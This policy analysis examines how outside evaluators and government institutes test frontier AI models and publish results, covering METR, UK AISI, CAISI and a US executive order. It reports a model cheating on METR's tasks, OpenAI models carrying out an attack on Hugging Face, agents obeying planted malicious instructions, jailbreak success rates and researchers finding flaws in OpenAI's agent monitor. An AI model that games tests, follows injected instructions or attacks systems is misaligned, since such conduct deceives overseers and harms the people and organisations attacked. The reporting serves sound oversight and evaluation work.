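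Altman had promised employee-level access, and few outsiders think OpenAI has delivered it. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators investigate. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the terms that Transluce and Apollo published largely support the criticism. The fairest view seems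 to be that of Mowshowitz (2026), who in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but says it falls short of what Altman promised.

Developers have reason to be cautious, because an evaluator that holds a company's secrets is another place from which someone can steal them. METR disclosed in August that it had suffered two security incidents earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key to publicly available models, and in the other, they probed its systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

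By early December the pledges had produced access and contracts, but few results. METR had published reviews of two chapters of Anthropic's August risk report, but it has written such reviews since October 2025, so these may not result from the new arrangement. The evaluators were only starting work at OpenAI. Transluce's six weeks run from early December into January 2027, and Apollo's work will take four months.

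### Three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

An earlier report by METR better shows what an outside evaluator can add. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and published a summary on 26 June 2026. One of METR's main measures is the time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. METR estimates it by giving the model tasks that would take a skilled person from minutes to many hours.

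METR estimated Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. A model cheats when it passes a test by exploiting a fault in the test instead of doing the work. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

An invented example shows how the scoring rule can have such a large effect. Suppose a model attempts ten very long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two.

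- If cheating counts as failure, the model has passed 4 of 10, or 40%.
- If the tester leaves out the tasks on which it cheated, it has passed 4 of 6, or 67%.
- If cheating counts as success, it has passed 8 of 10, or 80%.

The time horizon is the task length at which the model's success rate falls to 50%. Under the first rule, these tasks are too long for the model, but under the other two it can complete them, so the same behaviour gives very different horizons.

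Sol's highest figure is about 24 times its lowest. At 40 hours a week, 11.3 hours is about a day and a half of work, 71 hours is nearly two weeks, and 270 hours is almost seven weeks. METR could have accurately reported a test it had run by publishing only the lowest figure, which would have made Sol look like a modest advance, or only the highest, which might have led readers to think the model could replace a specialist for more than a month.

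Readers need all three figures to see that the model cheated often enough, on tasks that mattered, to change the result 24-fold. This matters for safety as well as measurement, since a model that cheats in a test may also cut corners in its work. The spread between the figures also gives readers reason not to rely on the result. An ordinary margin of error would not have shown this spread, because it covers only chance variation under one scoring rule and not the effect of choosing a different rule.

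Readers can also pick the figure that suits their question. A company that wants to delegate work to Sol should probably count cheating as failure, because it can't use a faked result. Someone who worries that the model could get around its controls would be unwise to count cheating as failure, since finding a loophole in a test takes some skill.

As with Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, publishing every figure also makes it harder for a developer to pick a convenient one later. If a safety framework required extra safeguards at 40 hours and the developer cited only the 11.3-hour figure, anyone who had read METR's summary could ask why the developer preferred that scoring rule.

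METR disclosed an estimate between a day and a half and seven weeks, which is of little use to someone who has to decide whether to release a model. Publishing only a single figure would have hidden this uncertainty without reducing it.

### Six days at OpenAI

In August, METR investigated an attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI's models had carried out in July. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit went to OpenAI to find out how the models had behaved and why. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI first gave them two days on site and then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

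The three investigators had far more material than they could read, and wrote that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents". They considered the agents' judgement and reliability significantly worse than those of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, added on X that the agents' output was often missing key details, wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

Mother Jones rightly concludes that this was not exactly a complete study, but it could say so only because the investigators had described their methods. If they had published only their conclusions, six days of partly automated reading would have looked like a thorough inquiry.

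Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the report, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the report has an appendix on methodology but leaves out the investigators' prompts and code. This omission matters more here than it would in most investigations because AI agents did much of the reading. The prompts determined what the agents looked for, and an outsider would need them to repeat the analysis.

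An evaluator with the right to publish also may not use it. METR is unusually frank about this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with several companies. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and told them it was giving notice, not asking for approval. But METR depends on good relations with companies and admits that this affected its decisions. It let participants drop out silently, challenged relatively few redactions and sometimes held back unflattering claims. Some supporting details were also removed from the public version without a note to the reader.

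An evaluator can reduce this problem by reporting on the redactions. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its developer's work, it saw the unredacted version and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four published criteria. It also tried to mark every conclusion that relied on evidence the public could not see, so readers know roughly which parts of the review to take on trust.

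### Whether access is enough

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) appeared less than two weeks after the pledges, and later events support the position in its title. In August the investigators had access to an enormous number of records but not the time to read them. Transluce will have access to an internal model but no right to publish what it finds. In each case, the public would learn very little about the quality of the evidence from an announcement of access.

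Companies can also describe access too vaguely for anyone to assess it. Goodfire says it will have "deep access" to OpenAI's models and systems, a phrase that could describe many different arrangements. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that evaluators often receive limited access, information and time, and that the field has no common framework for describing what they get. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it.

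Still, some evidence is impossible to get without access. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. Turning access into evidence also takes time, staff and permission to publish.

Cotra goes further than Brookings' title. She thinks the evidence itself should be public, as far as possible. Her argument concerns the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

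1. An auditor checks a definite claim by an agreed method.
2. Companies' claims about loss of control are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and no company makes a set of claims that covers all the important questions.
3. There is no settled method either. A model may do well on tests of its behaviour simply because training taught it to pass them.
4. An auditor's verdict would therefore depend mostly on the auditor's own judgement, which outsiders cannot assess unless they see what it was based on.

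She concludes that evaluators should for now behave less like auditors and more like scientists, who look for evidence and publish it. Companies could then copy safety methods that work elsewhere. Scientists outside the industry could help set standards; they would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than company staff from fast progress. Readers could also tell good evaluators from lenient ones, so a company would gain less from choosing a lenient one.

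Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact some material and that readers must trust them not to lie, but she does not want readers to have to trust their scientific judgement as well. The three figures for Sol show why this matters. An honest auditor could have chosen any of the three scoring rules, and a reader who saw only the verdict would not have known there was a choice.

Her argument is weaker for biological tests, where publishing the evidence can be dangerous. Companies that expect their internal records to be published may also refuse to admit evaluators at all, which is a serious problem while access is voluntary.

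In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) start from nearly the opposite position, arguing that public disclosure can never be enough because many details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They would give independent auditors deep access under strict security. The auditors would publish a summary or redacted report and give the full report to the company's board and sometimes a regulator. The paper compares this with finance, where companies routinely show auditors their confidential records.

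Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much an audit proves. At the lowest level, which they call the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole. The highest level is the only one at which auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about something important. Brundage and colleagues say that neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. For now, a favourable audit would therefore mean that a company looked safe, assuming it had not hidden anything serious. Such an audit is still useful if the auditor states that assumption.

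Some of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would presumably carry out such audits, and METR would also do the investigations Cotra proposes. Both proposals therefore come at least partly from people with an interest in them, though the people who do this work also know the most about it.

Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to include scope and reasoning, and Cotra allows redactions, so their disagreement is smaller than it looks. They differ over how much judgement is needed to get from the evidence to the conclusion. Little is needed to establish whether the developer left a second test out of the system card, or changed the threshold after seeing the result. A competent auditor with access to the confidential files can answer such questions with a yes or no, and the public loses little by not seeing the files. When a conclusion depends heavily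 on judgement, as with Sol's time horizon or the motives of OpenAI's agents, publishing it alone gives readers not much more than an expert's opinion, and they need as much of the evidence as the auditor can safely publish.

### What financial auditors have that AI auditors lack

The comparison with finance is useful, but it only partly supports Brundage and colleagues' argument. A financial auditor inspects a company's books in private and publishes a short opinion. Investors can rely on that opinion because several other things are public.

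A company's accounts are public, at least if it is listed on a stock exchange. Accounting standards, such as the Generally Accepted Accounting Principles in the United States, determine what the accounts contain and how the company calculates each figure. Auditors follow standards on how to gather evidence and when to qualify an opinion. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board also inspects the audit firms. Congress created it in 2002 after scandals at Enron and other companies whose auditors had approved misleading accounts. An investor can therefore see both the revenue figure and the rules behind it, and has to trust the auditor only about the underlying records.

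No general rule determines what an AI developer must claim about a model's safety or how to measure that safety. STREAM provides some standards for chemical and biological benchmarks, but following them is voluntary. Accountants have rules for when a company may count a sale as revenue, whereas METR had no agreed rule for how to count a task on which a model cheated.

Standards for evaluators are beginning to emerge. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions under which evaluators should operate, and Transluce will use it to document its conditions at OpenAI. This should help readers judge how independent an evaluator was, but it does not settle how safe a model has to be. OpenAI issued its own playbook for third-party evaluations in May 2026. The playbook can be useful guidance, but it is not an independent standard because the company being evaluated wrote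 it. In November OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations.

AI also has no equivalent of the oversight board. Brundage and colleagues want one that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. According to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, California has passed laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, which may become a first step toward such a board.

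AI should also avoid a weakness of finance, where companies choose and pay their own auditors, who then have a reason to be lenient. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. These rules are sensible, but OpenAI and Anthropic still decide which evaluators to admit, so an evaluator that hopes to return has a reason to be lenient even if it is unpaid.

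### Audits under Illinois law and the White House Accord

Illinois has gone further than California by legally requiring safety audits. The Decoder reports that Anthropic supported the bill, SB 315, and that Amodei now also wants mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a government agency that can block or withdraw a dangerous model. A legal requirement matters because a company can end a voluntary arrangement when the findings become uncomfortable. But an audit requirement directly benefits outsiders only if it includes a duty to publish the results.

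The federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Crowell & Moring list four commitments:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, for example for cyber and biological risks;
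- an internal team that makes sure these controls work;
- an independent external auditor that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the team and the auditor.

The Accord is not law, and suggests only that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time". OpenAI presented its November programme as support for its commitments under the Accord but, as Mowshowitz notes, did not mention Altman's stronger promise of 12 September.

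Officials met the companies on 3 December and set deadlines, according to a White House statement reported by the broadcaster CNA. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet to review its compliance.

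The auditor is due a month before the standards, so it may start work before there is anything definite to audit against. The companies will also write the standards themselves, so an auditor could confirm that a company follows its own rules without assessing whether those rules are any good, a weakness SB 53 already has.

The four commitments and the December deadlines don't require a company to publish what its auditor finds, so a company could meet every deadline and keep a damning report private. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. That committee can question managers and perhaps replace them, so it counts as a forum in Bovens's sense, but its members also have a duty to the company whose reputation is at stake. The signatories could fix much of this without revealing secrets by publishing the auditor's name, the scope of its access and its overall opinion,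 and by letting the auditor object publicly if the company misrepresents its findings.

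## Government test reports in Britain and the United States

Anthropic and OpenAI choose which outside evaluators to admit and can limit what those evaluators publish. A government institute should have more freedom, since taxpayers fund it and it doesn't need the companies' business. UK AISI has used this freedom to publish detailed results on American models, some of which it tested before release. CAISI has mainly published reports on Chinese models, and journalists reported in November 2026 that it had stopped publishing its research. Neither institute can force a developer to hand over an unreleased model, so both still depend on the companies for access.

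### Inspect, the British testing software

UK AISI runs evaluations on Inspect, which it released as open-source software in 2024. For each test, an evaluator supplies a set of tasks, an agent and a scorer. The agent is the part of the harness that lets a model act. The model reasons, uses a tool such as a command line, reads the output, and repeats this until it finishes or reaches a set limit. The scorer then marks the outcome. Inspect logs each step so that people can later check what the model did. In June 2026, UK AISI announced that it was releasing other parts of its research software.

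Two institutes that use different harnesses can't safely compare their scores, as the two results for Astra on ARC-AGI-3 show. CAISI also uses Inspect, which removes part of this problem. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) evaluates an open-weight Chinese model, which anyone can download and run. CAISI used Inspect's standard agent and allowed 500,000 "weighted" tokens on SWE-bench Verified. Output tokens count in full, unique input tokens at 23%, and total input tokens at 2%. If a model writes 100,000 tokens and reads 500,000 different ones, its total input might reach 10 million, because an agent rereads its record at every step. The weighted total would then be 100,000 + 115,000 + 200,000 = 415,000, which is within the limit.

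GLM-5.2, Inspect and the items in SWE-bench Verified are public, so a university could repeat this test and dispute the 75.3% that CAISI reported. It could not repeat PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, because CAISI keeps the items private. It also could not repeat CAISI's tests of special versions of American models with some safeguards disabled, because outsiders don't have those versions.

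### The Last Ones, a simulated network attack

The Last Ones is a simulated company network that UK AISI uses to test whether a model can carry out a long cyberattack on its own. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it has about 20 machines on four subnets. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. To reach the database, it must explore the network, exploit flaws, steal credentials, move from one machine to the next and work out how unfamiliar programs function.

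The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the harness as a standard agent with Kali Linux, hacking tools, and up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Software condenses the record when it gets too long.

In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. UK AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours for the whole attack. In May 2026, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had since supplied, succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10.

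UK AISI gives the number of attempts, so readers can judge how reliable these results are. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 11% to 60%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable and each completed the attack 45% of the time, they would still differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time by chance. Cooling Tower, a simulated network that includes industrial control systems, provides better evidence of an improvement. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed it before.

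The average number of steps completed can also overstate a model's progress. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains that the later stages take longer and demand more specialist knowledge, so a model that completes 22 of the 32 steps has done less than 69% of the work.

UK AISI also explains how the set-up biases the result. The attack is easier than a real one because the network has no human defenders or defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The token limit makes the result understate the model's ability, since Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached 100 million tokens. UK AISI concludes that the model can at least attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone has given it access, but says it can't tell whether the model could break into a well-defended one.

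### What UK AISI publishes and what it leaves out

The two posts on Mythos Preview would do well on many of the STREAM criteria for reporting a test, although STREAM covers chemistry and biology.

| | Included in the posts | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Number of steps, starting conditions, estimated human time | A copy of the network |
| Harness | Token limit and the fact that the agent was a simple one | The prompts |
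| Result | Attempts, completions, average steps and the range | Full records of the attempts |
| Limits | Missing defences, effect of the token limit | |
| Access | The fact that testing began before deployment | The terms agreed with Anthropic |
| Decision | Security advice for organisations | A threshold, or an opinion on whether to release the model |

UK AISI is equally open about the weaknesses of its trend estimates. These use a time horizon like METR's, but for cyber tasks and at a success rate of 80%. In February 2026 the institute estimated that this horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months. It discloses that it had timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks, that only six tasks take eight hours or more, and that a limit of 2.5 million tokens understates what models can do. When it recalculated the trend leaving out one model at a time, it got doubling times between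 4.1 and 5.0 months. These disclosures help critics look for faults in the estimate. But UK AISI describes the February figure as an internal estimate, so officials may have had it for months before the public did.

The posts give no reasons for what they leave out. Contamination is the obvious reason to keep the network private and could also justify withholding full records of successful attempts, but not the terms of access.

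Those terms matter most for unreleased models. UK AISI published its first Mythos Preview results after Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, but neither post says whether Anthropic had to approve the text or could have prevented publication. Developers publish some of the institute's other findings in their own reports, where they control the wording. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's report on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found.

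When UK AISI publishes nothing about a model, readers can't tell whether the institute didn't test it, found nothing of interest, or didn't have permission to publish. UK AISI says it has studied more than 30 systems and that the tasks it reports publicly are representative subsets of a larger collection. It could remove much of the doubt by listing the models it has tested and publishing its standard terms with developers, much as Anthropic has described what evaluators in each of its three tiers may publish.

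### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* lists its duties under the new name, which include unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities and assessments of American and foreign models. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models.

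| Chinese model | Date of report | American models compared | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 30 September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Behind the best American model on almost every benchmark |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Best Chinese model so far, but behind in hacking and programming |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind |
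| GLM-5.2 | 8 July 2026 (cover date) | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025 |
| Kimi K3 | 23 July 2026, with UK AISI | The strongest American models, as a group | 17 steps of The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 |

The September 2025 report used 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* says that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. With a common jailbreak (a way around a model's refusals), the DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In the same announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

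CAISI has published results that favor DeepSeek as well as results that favor American models, though a reader may reasonably suspect a government report that comes with a boast from a cabinet secretary. In 2025 CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best at a similar level of performance. In May 2026 it found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

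Because CAISI publishes its scores, readers can also check its summaries against them. In December 2025 CAISI described Kimi K2 Thinking as "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. Both models scored 40.0% on the benchmark Cybench. But on CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws, Kimi scored 50.5% and DeepSeek 36.7%, which is more than a modest improvement.

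Safeguards are also hard to compare. In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested American models with the extra filters that their developers provide to the public, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without added filters. The GLM-5.2 setup fairly tests what someone can do with a downloaded copy, but CAISI warns that Z.ai's own service might give different results. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of which company takes more care with the product it runs itself.

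### How CAISI reached "eight months"

DeepSeek's own tests suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out roughly two months earlier. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The difference depends on which benchmarks one uses and how one combines them.

CAISI combined its results with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the probability of success is

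p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI converts ability to a points scale, on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 received 1,260 points and V4 Pro 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. CAISI then plotted the leading models of each country against their release dates to find how far China trailed.

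The method reduces a model to a single ability, although V4 Pro's strengths were uneven. It scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience, a test of expert scientific reasoning, and on all three mathematics benchmarks. It was only a point behind on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and five behind on SWE-bench Verified. The large gaps were on three other benchmarks:

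- 32% compared with 46% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking challenges;
- 44% compared with 60% on PortBench;
- 46% compared with 63% on the unpublished part of ARC-AGI-2, an earlier puzzle benchmark from ARC Prize.

One explanation for the gap is that DeepSeek had tuned its model to well-known public tests, so private ones measured its abilities more accurately. Another is that CAISI's private tests happened to cover skills that V4 Pro lacked. CAISI says that it committed to its benchmarks beforehand, which is a good answer to the charge that it picked them to produce a large gap. A dated public list of the benchmarks would have let outsiders confirm this.

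Some of the inputs are also weak. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from a subset of the challenges and reported no other cyber result for the model, though cyber counts for a fifth of the overall rating. It kept using SWE-bench Verified after OpenAI had found at least 82 flawed problems in it. CAISI notes that its scores on that benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, software and token budgets. "Eight months" is therefore a rough summary. Readers can see that V4 Pro was nearly level with American models in mathematics and far behind in hacking only because CAISI published the separate scores.

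### American models as comparisons

CAISI appears to have published no comparable report on an American model since it took its present name. As the US AI Safety Institute, it published joint pre-release tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 with UK AISI in late 2024. The Action Plan explains part of the change. Access is another reason, since CAISI can download an open-weight Chinese model and test it without anyone's permission, but needs a voluntary agreement with an American developer to test an unreleased model.

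Still, its reports on Chinese models contain a good deal about American ones. The GLM-5.2 report gives scores on nine benchmarks for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with some safeguards disabled to measure their full ability. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack, Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and GLM-5.2 21.4%. GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview by five points on the hacking challenges, however, so which of the two is better at hacking depends on the test.

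The Kimi K3 assessment gives less detail. In its text, UK AISI and CAISI refer only to "the most cyber-capable" American models and give averages for the group. They also change GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score from 21.4% to 24% without explaining why.

Limited funding may be one reason CAISI has published so little. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, including part of a loan, and says UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. A lack of money does not explain why the separate reports cover only Chinese models.

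### How the reports stopped

On 5 May 2026, the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI test new models before release. By 11 May the announcement had disappeared. According to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026), the link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's website. The Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately respond to questions.

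In June, Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, gave a fuller account, all of it from unnamed people familiar with the matter. White House officials had told CAISI to remove the announcement while they completed an executive order on AI. After President Trump signed that order (Executive Order 14409), National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government put it into effect. CAISI continued testing models internally. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, said that the whole administration was working closely together on the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. She did not say whether the instruction existed.

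Some of the pressure to resume publishing came from the president's own party. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science office on 30 June (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that publication helped the United States keep its lead in AI, and cited the DeepSeek V4 Pro assessment (Budd, 2026).

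CAISI then published two more assessments. The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so CAISI must have released it on or after that day. CAISI published the Kimi K3 assessment on 23 July and updated it on 12 August. Officials may have relaxed the instruction, or it may never have applied to Chinese models, and the administration's public statements don't make clear which.

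Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August. According to the summary in *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), he asked about CAISI's lack of a permanent leader and missing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Khanna (2026) wrote that these results "are no longer being published", a narrower complaint than a total halt in publication.

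The reports support him on this point. CAISI measured how often models repeated the Chinese government's positions in its first DeepSeek evaluation and again for Kimi K2 Thinking, but the GLM-5.2 report has no section on this. However, CAISI had already left the subject out of its V4 Pro assessment of 1 May, a month before the executive order, so the June instruction probably doesn't explain the omission.

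On 8 November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and still had no permanent leader. The White House had dismissed one director in April within days of his appointment, and his successor resigned a few months later. Two unnamed former officials said the administration had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead officials to soften or suppress findings, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI, but pointed to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks he had commissioned.

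The Associated Press article does not mention the two July assessments. If it and the Wall Street Journal are both right, CAISI stopped in June, resumed in July for at least two Chinese models, and stopped again after the Kimi K3 assessment. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes many promises of investigations into technology and AI. From January, a committee could use a subpoena to find out what officials told CAISI in June and whether the instruction still applies.

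### What outsiders lost

Without CAISI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, readers would have had little official evidence against DeepSeek's claim to be about two months behind. CAISI published scores from tests that DeepSeek had not chosen, including items that were not public, and stated the agent, budgets and model settings it used. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond result to make sure that a faulty installation was not lowering the scores.

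Readers can use the assessment to question DeepSeek's claims about its model, but it contains no decision and no threshold at which the American government would have acted.

Other testers can replace some of this work because anyone can download DeepSeek's models. In July, UK AISI published its own estimate that open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. Far fewer testers can replace the work on unreleased American models. Even before June, CAISI wasn't publishing separate reports on those, so for these models outsiders mainly lost the comparison scores and a civilian body that might have published more.

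The lack of such reports became a practical problem when the administration made Anthropic cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Transformer says that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but that its evaluations had little influence on the outcome. Without a public report, nobody outside government can tell whether the tests supported the restriction, contradicted it or were ignored. On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked for an unclassified explanation of the policy, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They called the process a "black-box" and warned that customers might turn to Chinese models if they could lose access to American ones without warning.

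Jake Taylor, who helped set up CAISI in 2023 and now runs an AI company, proposes in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that the centre publish some of its evaluations of leading models alongside the government's classified ones. He expects the objection that publishing a test shows an adversary what to evade, and replies that the American government publishes the encryption algorithms that protect its own systems. People trust those algorithms because experts everywhere have tried to break them.

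Taylor's comparison with encryption supports disclosing methods and results, but it is weaker for test items. An encryption algorithm can be public because its security depends on a secret key, but a benchmark with public items is open to contamination. CAISI had already found a workable division with PortBench, publishing scores and a description but keeping the items private. The risk of misuse might justify delaying some results on American models, but not withholding the number of tasks, the token budget or the date of the test.

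## The classified American benchmark for AI cyber capability

CAISI published the scores and methods behind its reports on Chinese models. The American government has since built a more important benchmark and classified it. On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered several agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), to develop a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. A model that reaches the test's threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer can give the government access before anyone else outside the company gets it. The public can't see the test items, the scores, the threshold or the seven-page framework for these reviews, although a White House official implied in August that the framework wasn't classified.

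### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

The order was unusual for an administration that had mostly resisted AI rules. An article on the legal site Mondaq traces the order to models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, which can find and exploit serious software flaws on their own and in large numbers. Defenders who get such a model a few weeks before everyone else can use it to fix their systems in that time.

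Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), covers testing.

1. Three departments build the benchmark: the Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency). They had 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process". They also had to consult White House officials and the Commerce Department, through CAISI's parent agency, NIST.
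2. The process measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and fixes the threshold at which a model counts as covered. The Director of the NSA makes this determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the cybersecurity agency and others in the Department of War.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing is covered.
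4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The access is subject to rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
5. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Another section mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models.
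6. Nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, permit or preclearance for new AI models.

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, though many accounts describe them as coming before its public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model to themselves. The government could therefore have a covered model for a month, and selected companies could have it for several more weeks, before the public could use it.

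The order classifies the benchmarking process but doesn't explicitly require the threshold to be secret. It lists the Commerce Department among those consulted about the benchmark but not about the determination, so CAISI has no guaranteed part in the decision. The order also covers only cyber capability, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological virus but was poor at hacking.

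### The directive on Anthropic's models

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed that it could also restrict a model without the developer's consent. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, sent Anthropic a directive about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to *Complaint* (2026), filed by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply. The directive targeted foreign nationals, but it led to a worldwide suspension, presumably because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in that time.

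The Bureau later allowed a limited group of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, but it has not published their names or the criteria for choosing them. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. This account comes from Protect Democracy, which is suing the Bureau, but its court filings cite reports by CNBC and the legal site Lawfare for the main events.

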